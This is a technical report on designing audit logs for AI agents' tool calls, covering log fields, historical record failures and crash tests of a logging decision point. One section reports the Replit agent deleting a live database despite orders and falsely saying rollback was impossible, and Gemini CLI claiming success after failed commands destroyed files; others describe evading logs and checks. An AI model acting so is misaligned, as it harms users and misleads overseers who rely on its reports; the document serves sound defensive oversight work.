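Let F be the set of fields that a rule requires, and let R be the set of all fields that the log preserves about the steps relevant to that rule. Nian and colleagues show in their Proposition 1 that if any field in F is missing from R, the rule is undecidable, meaning that the log can't settle whether the agent complied. This follows from their definition, under which a rule is decidable only if R contains every field in F. Combining the relevant steps doesn't recover a field that is missing from all of them. They concede that this is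 "not a deep result", but it means that adding entries that omit the same field never helps. For example, if a log omits refund amounts, no number of entries is enough to check a limit on refunds.

The proposition holds in only one direction, because a field can appear somewhere in the log and still be missing from the entry being checked. For example, knowing the amount of one refund doesn't help a reviewer judge another.

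To measure how much a log can settle, Nian and colleagues define the Structural Policy Decidability Rate:

rate = number of rules the log can decide ÷ total number of rules

Suppose the shop has five rules and starts with a basic log that records the time, role, tool and decision for each call. The table shows which rules become decidable as the shop adds fields to the log. Each column includes the fields from the one before.

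| Rule | Basic log | Add arguments | Add result | Add delivery date and approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the support role may request refunds | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No paid refund exceeds $300 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| The shop never pays two refunds on one order | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| The shop pays no refund more than 30 days after delivery | No | No | No | Yes |
| A person approves any refund above $200 before the shop pays it | No | No | No | Yes |
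| Rate | 1/5 = 0.2 | 1/5 = 0.2 | 3/5 = 0.6 | 5/5 = 1.0 |

Adding the order number and amount doesn't change the rate at first, because the other four rules are about refunds the shop paid, and a log of decisions doesn't show which refunds were paid. Once the log also includes results, two more rules can be decided.

The definition is stricter than common sense. If every request in the second column was for less than $300, a reader could fairly conclude that the shop had kept to its limit, but the rule still counts as undecidable because the results are missing. The rate also gives every rule equal weight, so a log could score 0.8 and be useless for checking the one rule that protects the shop's money. Nian and colleagues do not say what score is good enough, and they have not yet used their measures in a complete audit of a deployed system. The table is probably the most useful part of the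 exercise because it shows the shop which fields to add.

### Logging decisions, actions or both

Some logs are built around decisions and others around actions. A log of decisions can capture refusals and unused permissions, which leave no action to record. If an agent tried 50 times to issue a refund above the limit and the control stopped every attempt, a log of actions would be empty, although the shop would want to know about the attempts. B argues that denials are the records people most often need and least often keep, but gives no figures for this.

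An unused permission matters for a different reason: the agent may still be able to use it. B would therefore require an entry at the start of every state that a reader may need to know about, such as "approved, not yet run". If no later entry follows, the reader can assume that the writer of the first entry still stands by it. Without that first entry, the reader couldn't tell what a lack of entries meant. B admits that these entries don't show whether work is progressing, because a component can truthfully record that it has started a task and then do nothing.

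The case for logging actions is that only an execution record can show what ran. Observe mode and the hook with exit code 1 both produce a denial for an action that still ran. A reader can't tell this from the logged decision unless it includes the mode and the reader knows how the caller treats a refusal. A decision log also contains no record of an agent that never requested a decision, a limit that B states.

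A log therefore needs both kinds of entry. Redpanda records authorization decisions in its audit log and execution details in what it calls transcripts. It suggests that investigators start with the audit log and then move to the transcripts.

That only works if the two entries share an identifier, so the reader can match them. Time and amount aren't enough, since the shop could pay two customers $240 in the same minute. The identifier must also belong to a single call. Claude Code gives hooks one id for the tool call and another for the user's prompt. The prompt's id also appears in Claude Code's telemetry, but one prompt can lead to several refunds.

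A shared identifier also prevents double counting. In Shaw's tests through the client library, the decision point was sometimes slow to answer. The library timed out on 65 calls by an observing role, let them run and recorded that it had no decision. The decision point also recorded decisions for the same 65 calls. Without a shared identifier, a reader could mistake these records for 130 separate calls, half of them unchecked.

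The main objection to fuller entries is privacy. Arguments and results can contain customers' names, messages and account details, so Redpanda warns its users to restrict access to the log. It may also redact values, and it cuts captured request and response bodies at 16 KiB. But redacting a field that a rule needs makes that rule undecidable. The shop's rules use the order number and amount but not the customer's message, so it can avoid most of this conflict by leaving the message out. Rules about what an agent may disclose are harder, because checking them may require text that the shop would prefer not to store.

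### The minimum fields

Designers can easily overlook a field that links a log entry to earlier attempts. Nian and colleagues describe a case in which a policy check blocked an agent's first email. The agent changed the text and tried again, and a person approved the second version. If the log shows only the email that went out, an auditor can't tell whether the agent followed the policy or found a way around it.

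The list below covers a call such as the refund. A field marked "both" belongs in the decision record and the execution record.

| Field | Record | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier of the call | Both | Without it, nobody can reliably match a decision with its execution. |
| Agent's role, and the person or system it acted for | Decision | The same call may be proper for one role and forbidden to another. |
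| Tool and arguments | Both | Comparing the two copies shows whether the call that ran was the one the policy checked. |
| Other facts that the rules use, such as the delivery date | Decision | Any rule that depends on a missing fact is undecidable. |
| Policy version and the result of each rule | Decision | A reader can repeat the evaluation and see whether any rule went unchecked. |
| Decision | Decision | This is the policy's answer, and the only trace of many refused calls. |
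| Mode and effective decision | Decision | These separate a denial that the operator meant to apply from a trial run. |
| Whether the component that wrote the entry also enforces the decision | Decision | If it doesn't, a denial may not have stopped anything. |
| Approver, answer and the arguments the person saw | Decision | An approval covers only the call that the person saw. |
| Link to any earlier attempt | Both | It shows whether the agent changed a refused call and tried again. |
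| Time of the decision and time of any signature | Decision | A signature added later shows only what the log contained at that later time. |
| Start time, end time and result | Execution | A start without an end points to a call that someone needs to look up. |
| Reference number from the outside service | Execution | It lets a reviewer find the same refund in the payment service's own records. |
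| Mark for any value that someone removed or shortened | Both | A reader could otherwise mistake a redacted amount for one that never existed. |

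## Cases in which the record was wrong

Plant operators, traders, election officials and courts have all relied on records that turned out to be wrong. The older cases involve no AI agents, but an agent's log can fail in the same ways. The harm ranged from none, in a laboratory, to hundreds of wrongful convictions.

### Commands recorded as results

On 28 March 1979, a light in the control room of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania led operators to believe that a relief valve had closed. The valve had opened as designed when pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, but then it stuck open, and cooling water escaped for more than two hours. The plant had installed the light after a relief valve stuck open there a year earlier. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) found that the light showed only that the control system had sent the signal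 to close the valve, not whether the valve had closed.

Other instruments showed signs of the leak, but the operators trusted the light instead. Investigators later got much of their data from a recorder that no regulation required. The reactor's manufacturer had installed it temporarily for the plant's start-up and never removed it. The alarm printer was less useful because it ran more than an hour behind events and jammed at one point.

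The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island estimated that the accident would cost between $1 billion and $1.86 billion if the plant could be repaired. The light was only one of several causes. The operators also cut back the emergency cooling water, and the commission concluded that the core would have survived the stuck valve if they had left the water running.

Some network switches have a similar fault. *What You Need to Know About SDN Flow Tables* (Kuźniar, Perešíni and Kostić, 2015) studies networks in which a central controller sends each switch rules for forwarding traffic. The controller can then send a "barrier" request, which the switch must answer only after it has processed all earlier messages. Developers therefore commonly treat the reply as proof that the rules are active.

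The researchers tested this on three hardware switches. They loaded each switch with 300 rules, then sent 500 small batches that each deleted one rule, added another and ended with a barrier request. Meanwhile, they sent traffic that the new rules should forward. For each rule, they compared the time the switch confirmed it with the time the first packet reached its destination.

Two of the three switches confirmed rules that weren't yet active:

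| Switch | Longest delay between confirmation and effect | Other behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| HP ProCurve 5406zl | 82 milliseconds in this test, and up to 250 with other numbers of rules | Regularly stopped replying for 300 milliseconds while its hardware caught up |
| Pica8 P-3290 | 400 milliseconds | Applied some rules in a different order from the one the controller sent |
| Dell PowerConnect 8132F | None | Confirmed rules only once they were active |

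The delay arises because a switch keeps one table of rules in software and another in hardware, and copying rules into the hardware table is slow. The HP and Pica8 switches replied before they had finished copying. Pica8's maker confirmed that the switch copied rules in batches and said later firmware removed the limitation.

Even a delay of less than half a second matters if the new rule blocks an attacker, because the controller will treat the block as active while the attacker's traffic still gets through. The HP switch also had a permanent fault. When two rules match the same packet, the switch should apply the one with the higher priority, but this switch applied whichever rule the controller had sent last. A confirmation can't reveal this fault, because it means only that the switch has processed the rule.

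Kuźniar and colleagues found these faults by sending traffic through the switches and checking where it came out. The faults caused no harm in the laboratory. The firmware they tested is now more than a decade old, so current switches may perform differently, but the results show that a confirmation can be premature even when the protocol defines exactly what it should mean.

### Knight Capital's unread error messages

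Knight Capital was an American broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails before the stock market opened at 9:30. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) confirms that the emails named Knight's order router and described an error as "Power Peg disabled".

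Power Peg was an old trading function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, but its code was still on one of the router's eight servers and began running when the market opened. Anyone who read the phrase literally might have found it reassuring. According to the SEC's findings, over the next 45 minutes, while handling 212 customer orders, the router sent "millions" of orders and made more than 4 million trades involving 397 million shares. The SEC's press release instead gives more than 4 million as the number of orders sent.

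Several mistakes combined to cause this. In 2005, Knight moved the code that counted how many shares the router had bought or sold for a customer, and did not retest Power Peg. Without that count, Power Peg had no signal to stop. In July 2012, Knight wrote new code that reused the setting that had once turned on Power Peg. A technician then failed to copy the new code to the eighth server, and nobody checked the work. On that server, the setting still started Power Peg.

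Another part of Knight's system correctly recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but this information never reached the router. Knight also had an account for trades that its systems could not match to the unfilled part of any customer order. This account was in effect a running list of discrepancies, and it began to fill as soon as the market opened.

Senior staff noticed the growing positions, but their monitoring tool sent no alerts and did not display the account's $2 million limit. It also fell behind when trading was heavy, which made its reports inaccurate. The account held trades from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the positions were coming from. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which caused those servers to run Power Peg too.

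Knight lost more than $460 million and later paid a $12 million penalty, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

The missing code on the eighth server also caused the emails, although they concerned a separate group of orders that customers had placed for pre-market trading. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. According to the SEC, nobody acted on them before the market opened or used them to diagnose the problem afterwards. At Knight, unlike at Three Mile Island, a record of the error reached people in time, but they ignored it. An organisation that sends an agent's error messages to a mailbox nobody reads has the same problem.

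The SEC also said that Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with the orders that had entered it. Knight's compliance department had reviewed the firm's controls the year before, but it mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. It did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

### Actions missing from the log

In November 2008, Humboldt County, California, counted its votes with GEMS, election software from Premier Election Solutions (formerly Diebold). During the election, officials deleted 26 "decks", or batches of scanned ballots, from the count. According to a news report on the state's investigation, reproduced in the Elections Transparency Project's *Archived News Articles*, the software's audit logs recorded none of these deletions. The logs also gave the wrong date for some actions they did record.

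Staff may have a legitimate reason to delete a batch of ballots, such as needing to scan it again. But a software fault also deleted 197 ballots that officials had meant to keep, and the audit log did not record the loss. Volunteers uncovered it when the county let them rescan all the paper ballots with a separate scanner and separate software, and their total did not match the official one.

The log was incomplete by design, because this version of GEMS did not record deletions. Trachtenberg and Friedman, writing on a campaigning website, reported that a Premier manager admitted this at a state hearing. Trachtenberg was not neutral, because he had written the software for the volunteers' scan, but the state's investigators reached the same conclusion about the logs. A Premier spokesman said that later versions had the same gap but the newest did not. California had not yet approved the newest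 version.

A county certified its election results without 197 ballots, and the state later held a hearing on whether to withdraw its approval of the election software. An election official could have found the gap in the software's log much earlier by deleting a test batch of ballots and checking whether the log recorded the deletion. A reviewer can test an agent's log the same way, by performing one action of each kind and checking which ones the log records.

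Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that can read an organisation's files to answer questions, had a similar logging gap in 2025. The organisation's audit log normally shows which files Copilot reads for a user. According to *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You*, by the security training company Pistachio, Copilot sometimes summarised a file without the log showing that it had read the file. Pistachio found the problem by chance in July 2025 while developing a product that relied on the audit log, when an entry that its tests should have produced was missing.

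A user could also cause the gap in the log deliberately, so an employee about to leave for a competitor could have used Copilot to go through confidential files without leaving the usual entries. Organisations with a legal duty to track access to personal data also depend on these entries.

Microsoft rated the flaw "important" and told Pistachio that it would release a full fix on 17 August 2025. *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (Redmond, 2025) confirmed that the records now include details of the files Copilot reviews. Pistachio describes the log as empty, while Redmond refers to missing file data in Copilot's audit records. Both would look the same to an investigator searching by file name, but if only the file data was missing, the investigator could at least have seen that someone had used Copilot.

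Neither account explains the technical cause or mentions any repair of older log entries. Nobody has linked the flaw to a particular theft or leak, and the OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025), an AI incident database entry, reports no specific harm. This is only weak reassurance because the missing log entries would have been the best evidence of harm.

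Microsoft also told Pistachio that it had no plans to inform customers. It did not give the flaw a public identifier because the fix would reach customers automatically. That reasoning makes sense for a flaw whose effects end with the repair, but a gap in an audit log still misleads anyone who later consults the log for the affected months. Pistachio later learned that Michael Bargury, of the security company Zenity, had disclosed the same problem a year earlier. A reviewer who relies on a vendor's log should therefore ask about past gaps as well as current ones.

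### The Post Office and Horizon

Of these errors, those at the British Post Office harmed people the most. In 1999, it began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. Postmasters, who run branches under contract, had to enter how much cash and stock they had at the end of each trading period. Horizon compared these figures with its own and showed a shortfall if the postmaster's were lower. The Post Office held the postmaster liable for the shortfall.

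Many of these shortfalls did not exist. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that bugs in Horizon had created losses that were "illusory rather than real". Some Fujitsu employees knew before the launch that Horizon could do this. The Post Office nevertheless maintained that the data was reliable and used it to prosecute people for theft, fraud and false accounting.

In the High Court's *Bates & others -v- Post Office* (2019), Mr Justice Fraser found that the Post Office's Horizon accounting system had bugs and also let Fujitsu's staff insert, change or delete a branch's transactions without the postmaster's knowledge. Horizon's chief architect, a witness for the Post Office, confirmed that an inserted transaction could look as though the postmaster had made it.

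Fujitsu kept no logs of its most privileged users before 2009. From then until July 2015, the logs showed when those users had logged on and off but not what they had done. Staff used one powerful support role 2,175 times between 2009 and 2019, and the court could not establish what they did each time. An entry under a postmaster's name was therefore weak evidence that the postmaster had made it. An agent's log has the same weakness if administrators can act under the agent's identity.

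Horizon also had no button for disputing a figure. To open for the next trading period, postmasters had to complete a statement based on Horizon's figures. They could object by telephoning a helpline, but the system did not record the dispute. Fraser held that nobody could criticise postmasters for "accepting" an entry when they had no choice. A log of human approvals for an agent is likewise weak evidence of agreement if the approver had no practical way to refuse.

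A dispute at a Post Office branch in Lepton shows how a better record could settle the matter. In October 2012, a customer paid a £76.09 telephone bill out of an £80 cash withdrawal and received £3.91 in change. Credence, one of the Post Office's management systems, recorded the postmaster as having reversed the bill payment. The Post Office demanded the £76.09. The postmaster paid, but denied making the reversal and brought in a forensic accountant.

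Fujitsu also kept an audit store, a separate archive that recorded the keys pressed in each branch and did not allow later changes. When a Fujitsu engineer consulted it, he found that the postmaster had not reversed the payment. If the postmaster had paid and said nothing, the Post Office would have kept the money and probably no one would have discovered the error.

The Post Office rarely made this check. It relied mainly on its management systems, and Fujitsu charged for audit data once requests exceeded a yearly allowance. The Post Office argued that consulting the archive for every correction to a branch's accounts would be disproportionate. Fraser accepted this for routine corrections, of which there were often more than 100,000 a year, but saw no sensible reason to avoid the archive when a postmaster disputed the figures. He considered the archive the best evidence of what had happened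 in a branch, although his judgment also mentions gaps and duplicate entries.

The closing codes in Fujitsu's support records were also unreliable. Support staff kept a file on each reported problem and gave it a code when they closed it. In some files, they ruled out user error but still chose a code that blamed the user. Fraser therefore rejected Fujitsu's statistics based on these codes. The text of the files was much more useful. In 2006, for example, an engineer wrote that one problem had "been around for years".

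Postmasters began complaining almost as soon as the Post Office had installed the Horizon system, but they could not investigate it themselves because they had access to transaction records for only a few weeks and could not see the central systems. The errors came to light mainly through a lawsuit by about 555 claimants, which gave their expert access to Fujitsu's files. By the end of the trial, the Post Office's own expert accepted that there was strong evidence of at least 12 bugs that had caused lasting errors in branch accounts.

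According to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, courts wrongly convicted many hundreds of people, and the Post Office wrongly held many thousands responsible for losses. Some went to prison, became bankrupt or fell seriously ill. In mid-2025, about 10,000 people were eligible for compensation.

Fraser found that the version of Horizon introduced in 2017 was far more robust than its predecessors, but the inquiry has since received evidence that may undermine this conclusion. The inquiry has not yet published its detailed account of who knew about the faults and when. In July 2026, its chair, Williams (2026), said in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* that the remaining five volumes were still some months from completion.

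### Agents that reported results that had not occurred

An agent built on a language model can also write a fluent but false account of its work. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent. Lemkin had told the agent to make no more changes, but it deleted the application's live database. It then told him he could not restore the data by rolling back to an earlier version. Lemkin tried anyway, and the rollback worked. Replit's chief executive apologised and promised to separate test databases from live ones.

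In the same month, a product manager named Anuraag Gupta asked Google's Gemini CLI, an agent that works through a computer's command line, to move some files into a new folder. Gupta later concluded that the command to create the folder had failed but the agent had continued as if it had worked. On Windows, a command to move a file into a missing folder can instead rename the file to the folder's name. Each file therefore overwrote the one before it, while the agent reported success. Gupta discovered the loss when he could not find the folder.

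Both accounts come from the users themselves, and neither case had an official investigation. In Gupta's case, a reviewer might have spotted the error at once from a log of each command's result. Lemkin's agent, however, falsely claimed that a rollback was impossible, which a reviewer could disprove only by attempting one.

Ordinary software can also record a false status when no language model is involved, as in the n8n workflow that marked a rejected step "Approved". The fact that fixed code wrote an execution record is therefore not enough reason to trust it.

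### Causes of the errors and how people found them

| Case | Why the record misled people | What exposed the error |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | The light showed the command sent to the valve, not the valve's position. | Other instruments, which the operators at first disregarded |
| Network switches | Two switches confirmed rules before their hardware applied them. | Test traffic |
| Knight Capital | Staff did not act on error messages, and the router did not receive the record of completed orders. | A growing pile of unmatched trades |
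| GEMS | The software did not log deletions. | A second scan of the paper ballots |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Some file reads left no trace in the log. | A test that should have produced an entry |
| Horizon | Bugs created false losses, and staff could alter accounts without adequate records. | Postmasters' complaints, the audit store and Fujitsu's internal files |
| Replit | The agent wrongly reported that a rollback was impossible. | An attempt at the rollback |
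| Gemini CLI | The agent apparently treated a failed command as successful. | A search for the missing folder |

The record was most often wrong because the component writing it had no information about the effect, as with the valve light and the two switches. An oversight log written by a decision point has the same limit. GEMS and Copilot instead left out actions that the software itself had carried out. Researchers have since found similar omissions in tests, including decisions lost in database crashes and tool calls missing from the records of SWE-agent, a coding agent.

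The records in these cases were mostly wrong when first written, rather than tampered with later. A hash chain would have preserved Horizon's false shortfalls and the Gemini agent's false reports exactly as the software wrote them. It might have revealed changes to existing Horizon transactions, but not a new transaction that Fujitsu's staff inserted through an accepted route.

People usually found the error by comparing the record with independent evidence, such as a paper ballot or a packet arriving at the wrong port. Often they could make this comparison only by luck. For example, the recorder at Three Mile Island was a leftover, and Pistachio was testing its own product. An organisation that wants to find such errors in its agent's log has to arrange the comparison in advance.

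Early warnings were also common. In 1977, a relief valve had stuck open at another American reactor. An engineer at the manufacturer warned that the same event at full power could damage the core, but nobody alerted other plants. Bargury disclosed the Copilot gap a year before Microsoft fixed it, and postmasters complained about Horizon for many years. Reading past complaints and support tickets is therefore an easy check. A reviewer should read the text of each ticket, because staff may have closed it under the wrong label.

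These cases show that a record can be wrong, but they can't be used to estimate how often that happens. They became public because someone lost money, went to court or stumbled on a discrepancy, so they exclude errors that nobody noticed. The number of accurate logs is also unknown. Even after a long trial, the High Court could not determine how many times Horizon had corrupted a branch's accounts, because the figures it needed did not exist for most of the system's life.

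## Checking that every decision leaves a lasting record

GEMS and Copilot never logged some of their actions. An oversight log can also lose an entry after the software has written it, for example when a database crashes. A reviewer therefore needs to know whether the decision point saves its record durably (in a form that survives a crash) before it sends its answer.

### What a hash chain can detect

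The formula for a hash chain shows how each entry depends on the one before it:

`h_i = SHA-256(h_(i−1) || e_i)`

Here e_i is entry number i, h_i is its hash, and || means joining the two pieces end to end. SHA-256 is a standard hash function whose result changes if even one character of the text changes. The first entry uses a fixed starting value, h_0.

Suppose the shop's log contains five decisions. The table uses invented hashes, cut to four characters. A verifying program starts from h_0, recomputes each entry's hash from the entry's text and its own previous result, and compares the recomputed hash with the stored one.

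| Entry | Decision | Stored hash | After someone edits entry 3 | After a crash loses entries 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Allow $60, order 7702 | 9c1e | Matches | Matches |
| 2 | Deny $310, order 7715 | 41d7 | Matches | Matches |
| 3 | Allow $240, order 7731 | b8a2 | Fails | Matches |
| 4 | Deny $95, order 7698 | 0f63 | Fails | Missing |
| 5 | Allow $180, order 7740 | e5d9 | Fails | Missing |

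In the fourth column, someone has changed the amount in entry 3 from $240 to $290 to hide an overpayment. The program now computes, say, 7c30 instead of b8a2, and carries the new value into entries 4 and 5, which fail as well. Replacing the stored b8a2 with 7c30 would repair entry 3 but not the other two, so the person would have to recompute every hash from entry 3 onwards to hide the edit. Anyone who can edit the log can do this, because SHA-256 uses no secret. Catching an insider therefore requires a signature that the insider can't forge or a copy of a later hash kept elsewhere.

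After the crash, by contrast, no check fails, because the three remaining hashes match and the entry numbers run from 1 to 3 without a gap. The program reports a valid chain, just as it would if the shop had made only three decisions. If only entry 4 had been lost, the program would have detected it, because the hash of entry 5 depends on entry 4.

### Keeping the end of the chain somewhere else

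*Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a way to protect logs on a machine that an attacker might take over. The same design appears in their *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*. The machine authenticates each point in a hash chain with a secret key, then replaces the key with its hash and destroys the original. An intruder finds only the current key and can't use it to recover the earlier keys needed to forge earlier entries. Schneier and Kelsey acknowledged that cryptography can't prevent deletion and can expose it only once the machine next contacts a trusted server.

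Ma and Tsudik found in *A New Approach to Secure Logging* that even then, while the log is still open, the server can't tell that the newest entries are missing unless it knows how many there should be. They proposed one combined signature over the whole log, updated with every entry, so that an intruder can't produce a valid signature for a shorter log. This probably wouldn't help after a crash that returns the whole database to an earlier state, because the older signature would be restored along with the older log.

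A more general remedy is for another party to hold the chain head, which is the latest hash together with its entry number. If the shop's auditor holds "entry 5, e5d9" and the log ends at entry 3, the auditor can tell that entries 4 and 5 are missing. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, built a system around this idea. Clients receive a signed summary of the log whenever they add an event and immediately pass it to auditors. The auditors can then demand proof that the current log contains everything the earlier summaries covered. The system uses a tree of hashes instead of a simple chain, which cut the proof that one event is in a log of 80 million from about 800 megabytes to 3 kilobytes.

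The 2026 IETF draft *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* would give an agent's records to an independent custodian, which would check that the sequence is complete.

The protection covers only entries up to the last head that the other party received. Oathpost periodically signs checkpoints over its log, but in Shaw's exports up to several hundred of the newest entries had no checkpoint yet. Sending the other party a head once a day would leave up to a day's decisions unprotected.

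The verifying software can also fail to detect deletions. Janus, a system that records an agent's decisions before its actions take effect, came with tests that removed pieces from the middle of a log, and its verifier caught every removal. However, *Janus* (Arslan, 2026) reports that the verifier accepted a log cut off at the end until a later test exposed the fault. A reviewer can repeat that test in minutes by deleting the last few entries from a copy of the log and running the vendor's verifier on it.

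### Recording first, then answering

It is better not to lose the entry at all. Oathpost follows the rule "no decision without a record", which for the refund on order 7731 works like this:

1. The decision point evaluates the refund against the policy.
2. It locks the end of the shop's chain so that no other entry can take the same place.
3. It checks that the entry isn't already there, computes its hash and adds it.
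4. It commits the entry and waits until the database has flushed it to disk.
5. It builds the answer, "allow", and sends it.

If anything fails before step 5, the decision point returns an error instead of a decision. If a fail-open client then runs the refund, it writes a gap marker to a local file to record that the call ran without a decision.

With asynchronous logging, the decision point answers first and writes the log entry afterwards, so a crash between the two steps can leave a refund with no record. Writing the entry first is better because a crash then leaves at worst a record of a decision that no client received, and a reviewer can see that entry and look up the refund.

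Asynchronous logging is common. Shaw lists an authorization layer for agents that refuses calls it can't decide on but writes its audit record only after answering. Open Policy Agent, a widely used policy engine that Oathpost also runs, holds its decision logs in memory, uploads them periodically and drops the oldest when the buffer is full.

Beshane (2026) argues in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* that if the answer is sent before the record is durable, a crash can always happen in between, and no queue or cryptographic proof can remove this problem. Beshane had previously published an asynchronous design with performance claims that the released prototype did not reproduce, and rebuilt it around this constraint. The new version, RuntimeGuard-AI V2, gives the caller a signed receipt that includes "durable=true" or "durable=false". A client that keeps its receipts can later challenge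 the operator to produce the matching entries.

The same choice can be hidden in a database setting. PostgreSQL, which Oathpost uses, normally reports a commit only after flushing it to disk. With synchronous_commit=off, it reports success before the flush, and a crash in the next few hundred milliseconds can erase the entry. The application's code still appears to record the entry before it answers, so a reviewer needs to check the setting as well as the code.

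*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), an IETF draft, has each record state whether the software wrote it before, during or after the action. The software must write records of denials beforehand, along with records of any action by which a high-risk system changes something outside itself. The draft forbids false values in this field, but the component that writes the record also fills in the field, and a reader could not detect a false value from a single record.

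### Testing the rule by breaking things

Shaw tested whether Oathpost keeps its promise when the software it depends on fails. The study defines a complete record by five properties:

| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Answer recorded | If a client received a decision, the chain holds exactly one record of it, with the same operation id and effective decision. |
| Single record | No request has more than one decision record. |
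| No phantom record | Every decision record belongs to a request that a client sent. |
| Chain intact | The entry numbers have no gaps or repeats, and every hash matches. |
| Fail mode honoured | A fail-closed role in enforce mode runs a call only after a recorded "allow". Every call that a fail-open role in observe mode runs leaves a decision record or a gap marker. |

To check the first three, Shaw needed a source outside the log. The client that sent the requests gave each one a unique operation id and kept its own list of the answers. After each run, Shaw killed the decision point so that nothing could be saved late, and a checker compared the client's list with the chain. Three separate tools verified the hashes or entry numbers, one of them using an exported copy without access to the database.

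Each run sent 30 requests a second for 75 seconds. In runs with a fault, the fault lasted from the 20th second to the 40th, except that when the decision point was the target, Shaw killed and restarted it three times. Shaw ran each of the 13 kinds of fault five times and added five runs without a fault, for a total of 70 runs and 155,946 requests. Clients received 125,112 decisions and 29,166 refusals, and 1,668 requests got no answer.

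The checker found no returned decision missing from the chain, no request recorded twice and no record without a request. All 70 chains passed verification. The service also recovered by itself, usually within one second after the fault ended and always within five.

A checker that never finds a loss might be unable to detect one. Shaw ruled this out with the deliberately weakened database described earlier, which ran with synchronous_commit=off. The checker found the seven lost decisions, at least one in every run, although every chain still verified. Clients had received these decisions between 2 milliseconds before the kill command and 75 milliseconds after it. An organisation that runs its own crash test should copy this step, because a clean result is weak evidence until the test has caught a known failure.

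The result is good evidence that the order of the steps works, but it does not estimate how rarely that order fails. The danger is concentrated in the few hundred milliseconds around each fault, so five crashes of each kind is a better sample size than 125,112 decisions. Shaw therefore rejects treating the decisions as independent trials, which would put the chance of a missing record below about 1 in 40,000.

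The tests all ran on one laptop that was in ordinary use at the time, with a development version of Oathpost. Shaw built both the product and the checker, and only the first property had a test in which the checker had to find a failure. The faults stopped programs but never cut the power. Shaw also assumed that every call reaches the decision point and that the operator is honest. A dishonest operator could delete the newest entries before a checkpoint covers them.

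For an auditor, the most serious omission is probably that no role in enforce mode received a denial during a fault. The study used only valid calls and calls in observe mode, so every decision that clients received took effect as "allow". The code saves allow and deny decisions in the same way, so there is no particular reason to expect denials to go missing, but the study did not test this.

### Records of decisions that arrived late or not at all

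The faults did produce the less harmful error, a record of a decision that the client didn't receive in time. This table groups Shaw's 13 faults by what they disrupted:

| Fault | Requests refused | No answer, but recorded | Answered after two seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database stopped, killed or frozen | 8,163 | 31 | 595 |
| Network to the database cut | 5,143 | 47 | 371 |
| Network to the database slowed | 4,829 | 205 | 567 |
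| Storage for the log filled up | 1,836 | 0 | 0 |
| Decision point killed | 352 | 4 | 833 |
| Policy engine killed or frozen | 5,562 | 0 | 0 |
| Store of recent call counts killed or frozen | 3,281 | 0 | 2,182 |
| Total | 29,166 | 287 | 4,548 |

The 287 recorded requests are about a sixth of the requests that got no answer. In one further case, the database saved an "allow" but crashed before confirming the save, so the decision point reported to the client that it had no decision.

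Answers that missed the client library's two-second limit were much more common, at 3.6% of all decisions. Nearly half of these late answers came from the two faults in the store of call counts, where the decision point waited one second for each lookup before timing out. A slow component can therefore cause more misleading log entries than one that has failed completely.

No decision point can prevent every such mismatch, because it can't save a record and deliver an answer over an unreliable network in one indivisible step. If clients sent their deadlines with their requests, the decision point could stop once a deadline had passed and so write fewer late records. Shaw suggests this change but hasn't tested it.

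### Gap markers and double entries

The tests described so far show the decision point's answers, but not whether a tool ran. Shaw therefore ran 17,810 calls through the client library, using a tool that kept its own log of its executions. Shaw killed the database, the decision point or the store of call counts in some runs, and left the others undisturbed.

No fail-closed call in enforce mode ran without a recorded "allow". The library refused 364 of these calls, though the chain held a decision for one of them. All the fail-open calls in observe mode ran, and each left a decision record, a gap marker or both. The library flushes a gap marker to disk before it lets the call proceed, so the marker should survive a crash of the agent's machine, but Shaw did not test this by crashing the client.

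There were 168 gap markers in all. A reviewer who looked only at the main chain during the database crashes would have missed 62 calls that ran without a decision. Oathpost delivers these markers to its collector later, so some may still be on the machines where the agents run.

The 65 calls with double entries all came from the runs in which the store of call counts failed. Shaw proposes that the library link each gap marker to the decision it stopped waiting for.

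A retry might also create a duplicate record. The library attaches a key to each call so the decision point can recognise a repeat and return its earlier answer. Shaw concluded from reading the code that the key wouldn't work if the database had saved the record but the decision point had reported an error. The retry would then get a new decision and a second record. This did not happen in any test.

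### The cost of recording first

Across five repetitions, one Oathpost customer could make a median of 58.5 decisions a second, with a range of 19.4 to 63.9, while 99% of answers arrived within half a second. At a steady rate, the median would be about five million decisions a day. That is far more than a shop needs for refunds, but a company with thousands of busy agents could reach the limit.

The limit comes from the lock on the end of the chain, which only one entry can hold at a time. Each entry holds it for about 13 milliseconds, so a chain can accept about 77 entries a second (1 ÷ 0.013). Customers have separate chains, and four customers together completed about three times as many decisions as one.

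Waiting for the disk takes about 2.5 of the 13 milliseconds. Shaw attributes roughly 4.5 milliseconds to messages between the decision point and the database, and says the rest probably goes to preparing and hashing the entry. Turning off durable commits, the unsafe database setting, raised the median only from 58.5 to 59.6 decisions a second, well within the variation between repetitions. On that machine, an operator who used this setting would have risked losing records for almost no gain in speed.

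The distance between the decision point and its database matters more. When Shaw delayed database traffic by 50 milliseconds in each direction, clients got about one decision a second, so an operator should keep the two close together.

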